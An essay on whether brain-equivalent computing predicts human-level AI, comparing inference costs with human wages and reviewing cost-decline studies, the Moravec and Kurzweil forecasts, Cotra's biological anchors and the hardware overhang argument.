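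The essay also explains why these models generated only about 50 tokens a second in each conversation. A chip near its peak speed needs at least 100 microseconds for a large matrix multiplication. A model with 100 layers does about 200 of these in sequence for each token, which takes at least 20 milliseconds, and it can't start the next token until it has finished. At 50 tokens a second, the 49-billion-parameter model performs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 200 times less than Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain. That much arithmetic costs 1.4 cents an hour at the reference price.

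So an employer can easily afford the arithmetic for whatever this model can do. It does not follow that the model is 200 times as efficient as a brain, because speed alone doesn't tell us how much work gets done. That depends on how many tokens the model needs for the task:

s = tokens used × FLOP per token / (brain estimate × seconds a person takes)

If a model uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token and the brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, s is 1 when the model uses 10,000 tokens for each second of human work, or 36 million for each hour. At a wage of $100 an hour, s can reach 36 before the model costs more than the person, which allows 1.3 billion tokens for an hour's work. Generating them one after another at 50 tokens a second would take ten months.

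Real costs are higher, partly because of memory. Storing DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters as 16-bit numbers takes 17 H100s. Running a private copy for a single user would cost about $47 an hour for those chips, compared with about a cent for the arithmetic alone. AI companies avoid this by serving many users with the same copy.

According to the essay, hardware with the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run these models at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so its author sees no meaningful sense in which they think faster than people. A reader objected that what matters is how quickly a system solves a problem, however many FLOP it has. In reply, the author estimated that a model writes about 20 words a second and a fast typist about one. If the two drafts were equally good, the 49-billion-parameter model's s for drafting would be about 1/4,000. The objection is right for drafting and any other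 task a model does well. But a brain estimate is meant to cover everything a brain does, including tasks these models still fail, and a low s for drafting doesn't tell us what s is for those tasks.

### Definitions based on performance

Other definitions are based on what a system can do. AI Impacts' surveys, for example, use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the formula, this requires h × s to be below 1 for each task. A single task that machines cannot do, or can do only at great expense, would postpone the date when the definition is met, even if s is tiny for all the others.

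*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing research organisation METR, defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR warns that a system with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a professional's day of work. A closer comparison is a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score.

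Cost has little bearing on METR's headline figure, the time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord reports in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) that METR lets each model work until its performance levels off, without trying to limit spending. Cheaper chips would therefore lower METR's bill but leave the horizon about the same. METR (2026) accepts that the time horizon does not fully specify a budget. This matters little if a system stops improving while it is still much cheaper than a person, but more if it is still improving once it has cost as much as a person would.

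ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its scores are much more informative when reported with the cost per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 run in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle on the most expensive setting of its o3 model. That would pay a person for 30 hours at $100 an hour. Chips a thousand times cheaper would have cut the cost to $3, or less than two minutes of the person's time, but the model would not have solved any more puzzles. Better software can both raise the score and lower the cost.

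The table shows how each definition would treat a machine with excellent, almost free hardware and poor software.

| Definition or measure | What it covers | Does cost count? | Excellent hardware, poor software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level hardware | Operations per second for a given cost | Yes | Meets the threshold |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task that human workers do | Yes, for each task | Falls short |
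| Time horizon | Length of the tasks a system completes half the time | Hardly | Short horizon |
| ARC-AGI with cost per task | Share of puzzles solved, and the price of each attempt | Yes, as a separate figure | Low score, low cost |

### What agents and people cost on the same task

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on the same office tasks. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents built with the free OpenHands software cost $0.94 per task with OpenAI's GPT-4o and $2.39 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88% less time.

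These averages include tasks that the agents did badly, and according to the study, the saving is available only once agents reach the quality an employer wants. Checking the work can also use up the saving. If an employee who costs $50 an hour spent 27 minutes reviewing and repairing each result, the Claude agent would cost as much as the person it replaced.

Ord looked at how the comparison changes with the length of the task. He took METR's chart of time horizons against spending and divided the agent's cost for a task by the hours a person would need for it. A human engineer on this chart costs $120 an hour. The last column below divides the agent's cost by the engineer's, which gives h × s without a brain estimate.

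| Model | Tasks | Cost per hour of human work | Ratio to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 | Where its performance levels off | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | About 45 minutes | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours | $120 | 1.0 |
| o3 | At its cheapest | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3 | About 1.5 hours | $350 | 2.9 |

A two-hour task takes a person 2.7 times as long as a 45-minute task, but costs about 25 times as much to do with GPT-5. So s varies with task length even for a single model. GPT-5 is far cheaper than a person on short tasks, costs about the same near the limit of what it can do, and cannot do tasks beyond that limit at any price.

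All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ord doubted some of the prices. METR had apparently estimated OpenAI's costs from those of an older model, so the true figures for GPT-5 and o3 could be several times lower. On the other hand, an agent working at its time horizon fails half the time. If the employer could spot each failure at no cost and each retry was as likely to succeed as the first attempt, a completed task would cost twice as much as the table implies. It would cost more if the agent kept failing at the same tasks.

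METR has since proposed a measure that includes cost. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, starting from a record of 86 seconds. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of labour, worth very roughly $2,500.

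METR then ran six agents and estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR timed the results again. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but at the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of only about 1.2%. Spending more on the agents did little to help. METR attributes this to each agent being able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run does not double the gain.

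The experiment also shows that much of a task's computing can happen outside the AI model. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the cost went on test runs of the small language model, because each agent had constant use of four H100 machines and probably used them wastefully. The human figure covers only labour, not what the contributors spent on their own tests. Both points make the agents look more expensive than necessary. But METR did not expect a more economical set-up to change the expenditure horizon dramatically or to produce larger improvements, since the agents had mostly run out of ideas. Cheaper hardware would presumably make little difference for the same reason.

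METR expects the measure to stop working eventually, because it depends on agents running out of improvements sooner than people do. Once that is no longer true, there will be no budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents.

### How fast a given performance gets cheaper

Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. That alone would cut the cost of achieving a given result by a factor of 1.49 a year, but on several benchmarks the cost has fallen much faster.

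Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level; a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price on dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how quickly the price of achieving a given score fell, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

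The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science exam and 11.7 on the mathematics test. The estimate for programming was 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points. Its 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%, so it is consistent with no progress.

Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and some from sellers cutting their profit margins. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and rent out, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on both the science exam and the mathematics test. Dividing this by the yearly fall in chip prices leaves a factor of about 3 for software, and Epoch AI's newer chip figure gives a similar result (4.6 / 1.49 = 3.1). "Software" here includes better training data and designs that use only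 part of the model for each token.

That factor applies to the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, including those that offered no improvement on earlier ones, the price of achieving a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper chips alone would have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers were often pursuing other goals, such as faster answers.

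*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), an Epoch AI report written with Luke Emberson, finds an even faster fall. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Chips improving at 49% a year would take more than six years to match one year of that fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives a similar ratio for the history of computing, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the historical figures for computing end in 2001.

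Their example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. It cost about 30 cents a question with o3 in early 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026, the latter according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026). At $100 an hour, 30 cents pays for 11 seconds of a person's time and $0.0004 for 14 milliseconds, neither of which is long enough to read the question. At the reference price, $0.0004 rents an H100 for about half a second, which is half a second of brain-equivalent computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. So unless OpenAI sells at a loss or has much cheaper chips, s for this exam is far below 1.

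The price in this example fell about 725-fold in under 18 months, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. Part of the difference is that new abilities get cheaper fastest. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports the study's finding that costs fall 66% a quarter when a score is first reached and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Roodman and Emberson suggest that a new ability may at first sell at a premium because few companies offer it, so the price would fall faster than the cost of providing it. Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, although the authors don't think this could explain the whole result.

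*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall. It combines 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 annually, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. This is not much faster than chips improved. All of the fall came from more capable models arriving at similar prices, since sellers barely changed the prices of existing models. The price for equal capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

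Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman's follows only the cheapest way of reaching each score. This explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, since the prices of the cheapest models above two capability levels in Zhu's data also fell by only 37% and 57% a year. Zhu's figures also depend on which benchmarks are included. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated fall is 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero.

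A price per token can also mislead if newer models use more tokens per task. Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task and found that the data "do not establish a quality-adjusted decline", though they do not rule one out. The token counts all come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

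Better software has also reduced the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that this requirement falls about 3-fold a year, while chip price-performance improves 1.3-fold. At the 3-fold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives one way to check such estimates, which is to find later models that match an earlier one with less training compute and fit a line through them. These figures are not direct evidence about s, because they describe the computing needed to train a model and s concerns the computing needed to run it.

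The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as any given level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This can happen while prices fall. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much computing, a new top score costs ten times as much. On the science exam, roughly half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending.

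A new ability may therefore first appear at well above human cost, and the rate of decline then determines how long employers have to wait. On hardware trends alone, the tenfold fall that AI Impacts thought might be necessary takes 4 to 16 years. With software included, the wait could be much shorter:

| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone (Epoch AI) | 1.5-fold | 5.8 years |
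| Token at equal capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Science exam (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years |
| Mathematics test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.7-fold | 11 months |
| Five benchmarks (Roodman) | 13-fold | 11 months |

The shortest times come from exams and games, where a computer can check every answer. People's jobs also include long tasks with no answer key, and nobody has yet measured how quickly those get cheaper.

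## What brain-level hardware predicts about AI

In 2015, Grace described two extreme views of what happens when large projects can afford as much computation as a brain performs. On one view, the brain uses fairly simple algorithms, so human-level AI follows almost as soon as someone tries brain-like software on a big enough machine. On the other, the brain depends on algorithms nobody has discovered, and replacing them with brute force would take unimaginable amounts of hardware. Grace expected the truth to lie in between, but still thought human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive around the same time as human-level hardware.

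Readers of Moravec's 1998 essay debated whether hardware was what limited AI. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, and apply it to other problems. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed and that the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming". Deep Blue had a thirtieth of the power in Moravec's brain estimate, so the full amount would have cost about $180,000 on Clemmensen's figures. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) suspected that a lack of knowledge held many fields back more than a lack of speed. Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines, but he called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time.

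### What an uneventful crossing would show

Grace pointed out that the threshold could be used to test how much hardware matters. If we were sure that hardware had passed it and nothing much had happened, we could rule out hardware being overwhelmingly important, and start to doubt that it is even fairly important. In 2017, AI Impacts made a weaker version of this argument, giving a 30% chance that hardware had already crossed the threshold and taking the absence of human-level AI as some evidence against hardware being the most important factor.

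The test requires a date for the crossing, which depends on the brain estimate. If the ceiling is $100 an hour, then by Grace's prices the crossing came in about 2009 for Moravec's estimate, 2015 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 2019 for Kurzweil's 10¹⁶. Hardware for 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more still costs more than that to rent.

A small calculation shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose someone starts with a 40% belief that hardware decides the matter, meaning that human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving within ten years of the crossing. Otherwise, the chance is only 10%. Human-level AI has not arrived. The belief that hardware decides should then fall as follows:

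| Chance that hardware crossed at least ten years ago | Belief that hardware decides, after seeing no human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 30% | 33% |

If we are certain that hardware has reached brain level, the absence of human-level AI nearly eliminates the belief that such hardware predicts it. If we put the probability at 30%, the belief hardly changes, because the most likely explanation for the absence is that hardware isn't good enough yet.

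The absence of human-level AI should also change estimates of how much computation the brain does. In the 50% case, the chance that hardware reached brain level ten years ago falls to 37%. For someone who was certain from the start that hardware is the deciding factor, it falls to 9%. Such a person can always conclude that the brain does more computation than people thought, so the test cannot settle the dispute without independent evidence about the brain.

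The calculation also treats human-level AI as something that either exists or doesn't. Programs developed in the decade after 2015 can write essays and software and pass science exams, but they still can't do everything a person can. Someone who believes hardware predicts AI progress could reasonably say that human-level AI is arriving late rather than not at all.

### Moravec's forecasts

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10 trillion operations per second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach this speed by the end of the 2000s and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers reached it early. Moravec recounts that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. The $1,000 computer also seems to have arrived early, since that speed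 cost about $260 in H100 chips at the end of 2025, not counting the rest of the computer.

By 1998 he had raised his estimate to 100 trillion instructions per second. In different writings, he predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach this speed between the 2020s and the late 2030s. At the average price of AI chips sold at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought up to 8.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is just short of his target if one instruction counts as one FLOP, and about three times the target using Grace's conversion. His hardware forecast is on schedule under either conversion.

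Moravec's forecasts about AI have done worse. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls thinking in 1978 that a crash programme might achieve humanlike performance in as little as ten years. He raised the estimate to twenty years in later versions of the article and to forty in 1988, and in 1998 he still estimated forty. The early forecasts assumed spending that never came, so they don't count as plain failures, but the expected arrival moved from 1988 to 2038 in two decades.

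He also made predictions that we can check sooner. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, describes four generations of robots, each matched to an animal's brain:

| Generation | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by about 2010 | 5,000 | Lizard | Simple chores, each with its own program |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
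| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulation |
| Fourth, by 2040 | 100 million | Human | Abstract reasoning |

Moravec's first generation of robots was supposed to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2009, he estimated that an ordinary home computer had 10,000 MIPS, twice what such a robot needed, but nobody was selling the robots. His more modest predictions were more accurate. He thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide a vehicle around an unfamiliar factory, and by 2004 the company Seegrid was building such vehicles with about that much computing power.

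Moravec also got the order of the generations wrong. He thought that AI's founders had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce conscious reasoning directly, without the unconscious perception and movement that evolved first. He expected robots to build that foundation in lizard, mouse and monkey stages. Language models now do a good deal of abstract reasoning without having gone through those stages, while general household robots are still difficult to make.

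*Rise of the Robots* also says the whole approach would be wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. It is too early to say whether housework is such a skill, because a computer inside a robot has to be small, cheap and light on power, and companies have spent far less on training robots than on training language models.

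### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. In the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he derived his growth curve from three assumptions. The power of computers, V, is proportional to what people know about building them, W. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power and to the resources spent on it, N. These resources themselves grow exponentially:

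V = c₁W, dW/dt = c₂NV, N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Together these make W, and therefore V, grow faster than exponentially, so the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Kurzweil thought it had already fallen to one year.

Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's later work for *The Spectator*, writes that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and buys about 48 billion now. That is a 4,000-fold increase, whereas Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 required an increase of about 830,000-fold. At Honigmann's figure, $1,000 buys about 200 times less computing power than Kurzweil predicted.

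Kurzweil was more careful about software than his critics sometimes suggest. In Edge's interview *The Singularity*, he called the software question "more controversial" than the hardware one. In his 2005 book, he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts objected that he never compared this progress with hardware or measured it in years, so it was unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

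The AI forecast has done better than the hardware forecast. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute Turing tests in which judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was playing a persona. That is a weaker result than Kurzweil predicted, and his public bet on the Turing test requires two-hour conversations. He has not changed his date. In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that human-level AI would arrive by 2029 at the latest, according to a South Korean newspaper report (이, 2026, *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*).

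If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, that won't show that his method was right. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that in 1999 he used data on the price of computing to arrive at the date. But computing is far more expensive than he expected, and companies made up for the difference by spending much more than $1,000. Today's AI programs also learned mainly from text, not from brain scans.

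### Forecasts from the largest machines and the $1 million machine

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the brain with the largest computers instead of the cheapest. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He estimated that human-level intelligence needed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second and that supercomputers would reach the top of this range between 2015 and 2024. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, so the hardware forecast was right. He also forecast superhuman AI within the first third of this century, a deadline that has not yet passed.

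He and Sandberg later estimated when a brain simulation would cost $1 million. The dates depend on the simulation's level of detail and on whether the price trend comes from supercomputers or ordinary computers. The last column below starts from the average AI chip at the end of 2025 and applies Epoch AI's growth rate of 49% a year.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary-computer trend | Current trend in AI chips |
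|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Electrical behaviour of cells | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 2055 |
| Chemistry of cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 2072 |

At the rate AI chips are improving, every date falls between the two forecasts. The last column is somewhat optimistic because it uses 16-bit numbers and an average price that may be too low.

These dates are for hardware only. To simulate a particular brain, researchers would also have to scan it in enough detail and know how to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human brain simulations should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical behaviour of cells was detailed enough. On the current trend, the cost of hardware for that level of detail would fall to $1 million slightly later, though a government could pay much more for the first simulation.

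### Creating a system and running it

Human-level hardware can perform enough operations per second to run a mind, but someone has to create the mind first. Today that means training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system.

The Virginia Tech cluster of 2004 had enough arithmetic speed to run DeepSeek-V3 20 years before the model existed, but far too little to train it. The model needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate each token, so at 10¹³ FLOP/s the cluster could have generated at most about 135 tokens a second, and slow links between its computers would have reduced this. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token instead of two, and DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have taken the cluster more than 10,000 years.

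So even if someone in 2004 had known how to build DeepSeek-V3, they could not have trained it. Someone has to be able to afford to train a system before it can exist, and employers can use it only once they can afford to run it. Moravec allowed for part of this with his factory supercomputers, but he did not account for the cost of training in his forecast dates.

*On AI and Compute* (2019) considers the computation used to train AI. It discusses Carey's milestone of 18 years of brain computation, roughly 10²⁵ FLOP if the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and predicts that a project will reach it within five years. GPT-4 did so within that period, with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training before its release in 2023.

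The post also discusses a 300-year milestone, about how long a person would take to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero played in training. According to the post, the computation needed for human-level AI probably lay somewhere around these two milestones. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about five times the 300-year figure, and it was not human-level at everything. Either the brain performs more than 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or AI algorithms still learn much less efficiently than people do.

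### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed forecast of this kind, to estimate when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Drawing partly on Carlsmith's study of the brain, she assumed that such a system would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. She chose a figure ten times his central estimate because engineers might not match the brain's efficiency.

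To estimate the cost of training, she used several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

At the reference price, that much computing costs about $720,000. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Cotra did not expect the original amount to be enough, because a child's brain starts with a structure that evolution has shaped, and machines typically need far more examples to learn. She raised the figure considerably and still gave this anchor little weight.

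| Anchor | What it is based on | Training FLOP, roughly | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity up to adulthood | 10²⁴, before her adjustment | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
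| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems that led to humans | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that none of the anchors is high enough. The "horizon" in three of them is the time a system must act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra calculated those anchors as:

training FLOP = FLOP/s to run the system × seconds per example × number of examples

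She estimated the number of examples from the size of the network. If a system has to work a thousand times as long before it gets feedback, training takes a thousand times as much computation, so the three figures are a factor of a thousand apart. Even the lowest is 2,000 times the computation that went into Grok 4.

She then worked out how much computation the largest project could buy each year, given its budget and the price of hardware. She assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the amount required. This gave a 50% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by about 2050.

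### The dispute over the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He mainly objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He observed that nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He also argued that each major discovery reduces the computation required, and that nobody can predict discoveries by extending a smooth curve.

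*On AI and Compute* contains an example that supports him, although it was written for another purpose. It uses neuron counts to place AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, at about the level of a blackbird. A reader replied that the blackbird was far more impressive because it copes with the real world and learns without playing millions of games. But AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so similar amounts of computation had produced very different abilities.

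Yudkowsky's historical evidence was weaker. He said Moravec had used this method to predict human-level AI by 2010 and had been wrong. Other readers objected that Moravec had predicted a $10 million supercomputer with enough speed by 2010, and human equivalence by 2028.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, replied that he used the anchors mainly to put rough bounds on the date, not to find the most likely year. Yudkowsky's analogy is a weaker objection to this more modest claim. If evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, engineers who can do better than chance should need less computation than evolution used. But evolution's total, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is so far out of reach that the bound is of little use for predicting the next few decades.

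Other critics argued that the horizon idea made the anchors too pessimistic. By the same formula, they said, machines should still have been far from matching a monkey's vision, but by some measures machines had already matched it. Later models partly support this criticism. Most of a language model's training gives it feedback on every token, yet GPT-5 could do some of METR's two-hour tasks. Developers also add training on longer tasks, so feedback over longer periods may still matter.

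In 2022, Cotra moved her median date from 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that training with quick feedback was more likely to be enough, and she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research.

Several of her assumptions can now be checked against what happened:

| Assumption in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The largest training run costs $1 billion by 2025 | Grok 4's computation costs $380 million at the reference price and peak speed, or $950 million at 40% of peak |
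| Computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, or 32% a year | 49% a year since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| Algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3 years | It falls about 3-fold a year for a given ability, on one estimate |

Her forecast for spending was very good, and her forecast for hardware was a little slow. The largest error was in algorithms, where Yudkowsky said the method was weakest. Halving the computation required every two and a half years reduces it about 5-fold in six years, whereas a 3-fold fall every year reduces it about 700-fold. The comparison isn't exact, because the 3-fold figure measures how quickly the computation needed to train existing abilities falls, and the algorithms for transformative AI may improve at a different rate.

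### Hardware overhang

If software is the last thing missing for human-level AI, hardware may keep getting cheaper long after it matches the brain. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg explored the consequences in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). Once someone wrote the software, the surplus of cheap hardware, often called a hardware overhang, would let them run a very large number of copies immediately. If those copies could do research, progress might speed up abruptly. If hardware were the last thing missing, the first system would be slow and expensive, and society would have more time to adjust.

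If human-level software needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a company spending $1 million an hour could run about 10,000 copies at Grace's 2015 price, or about 365,000 at the reference price. On this argument, the later the software arrives, the more sudden its effects will be, because cheaper hardware will let companies run more copies from the start.

Training takes so much computation that it creates its own hardware overhang, even if hardware was the main obstacle to creating the system. A company that does 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 100 days has hardware that performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. When the training ends, the same machines can do enough arithmetic to run about 58,000 copies of a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

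However, the argument assumes that the hardware is available. In 2026, chips are in use and rental prices are rising, so a company with new software would have to divert chips from other work or outbid other customers for them. An overhang is more plausible for companies that already own large clusters than for everyone else.

The surplus also shrinks if new abilities need a lot of computation at first. OpenAI's o3, for example, cost $3,000 for each ARC-AGI puzzle. Developers generally use as much computing as they can afford to get the best result. The surplus is also smaller if software improves gradually, because earlier versions will already be using much of the hardware when the human-level version arrives.

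Many copies of an AI system may not speed up research in proportion to their number, just as a second run of an agent did not double the gain in METR's speedrun experiment. Copies of a more capable system might do better, but they would still have to share the chips needed for experiments.

### What the progress of 2023 to 2026 supports

Several kinds of evidence suggest that more computing power leads to better AI. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the computation used in training grew about 25-fold, and models became much better at mathematics, science and programming. The timing also fits. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, hardware could match it at human cost by about 2015, training runs used more computation than a brain performs in a lifetime by the early 2020s, and capable general-purpose AI followed shortly afterwards. *On AI and Compute* cites the machine learning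 pioneer Richard Sutton, who found that, throughout the history of AI, simple methods with more computation had usually beaten attempts to build in human expertise.

Price trends support the case for algorithms and data. Chips improved by 49% a year, but the cost of reaching a given score on several tests fell between 5-fold and 13-fold. Hanson's point about knowledge looks stronger than it did in 1998, since language models depend on enormous amounts of human writing. But the models extracted that knowledge from text by using a great deal of computation, which is closer to Moravec's view. Researchers did not have to enter it by hand, as many in 1998 expected they would.

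*On AI and Compute* discusses researcher Ben Garfinkel's response to the news that AI projects had been using far more computation than people realised. He argued that if capability is roughly computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and computation is higher than expected, the algorithms must be worse than expected. Progress should then slow when budgets stop growing. The post takes this argument less far, because nobody can measure capability precisely enough to rule out that it was also higher than expected.

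A rough calculation can divide up the growth. Training computation grew about 4-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.5, and bigger budgets and longer runs explain the other 2.7. Better algorithms and data contributed about as much as another 3-fold increase in computation:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
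|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.5 | 16% |
| Bigger budgets and longer runs | 2.7 | 40% |
| Better algorithms and data | 3 | 44% |

By this count, whether hardware led depends on whether "hardware" means the total amount of computing or its price. The amount accounts for more than half of the growth, but the price, which is what the definition of human-level hardware measures, accounts for only about a sixth. Companies bought far more computing once the results seemed worth the money, rather than waiting for a brain's worth of it to become cheap.

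The shares are approximate, because they come from comparing two models from different companies and rely on a single estimate for algorithms. The sources of growth also depend on each other. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and investors pay for more chips when algorithms improve. Since all three sources grew together from 2023 to 2026, we can't tell from the record how far any one of them would have gone alone. If models kept improving at the same rate during a long chip shortage, while computing stayed flat, that would suggest that algorithms contribute more than computing.
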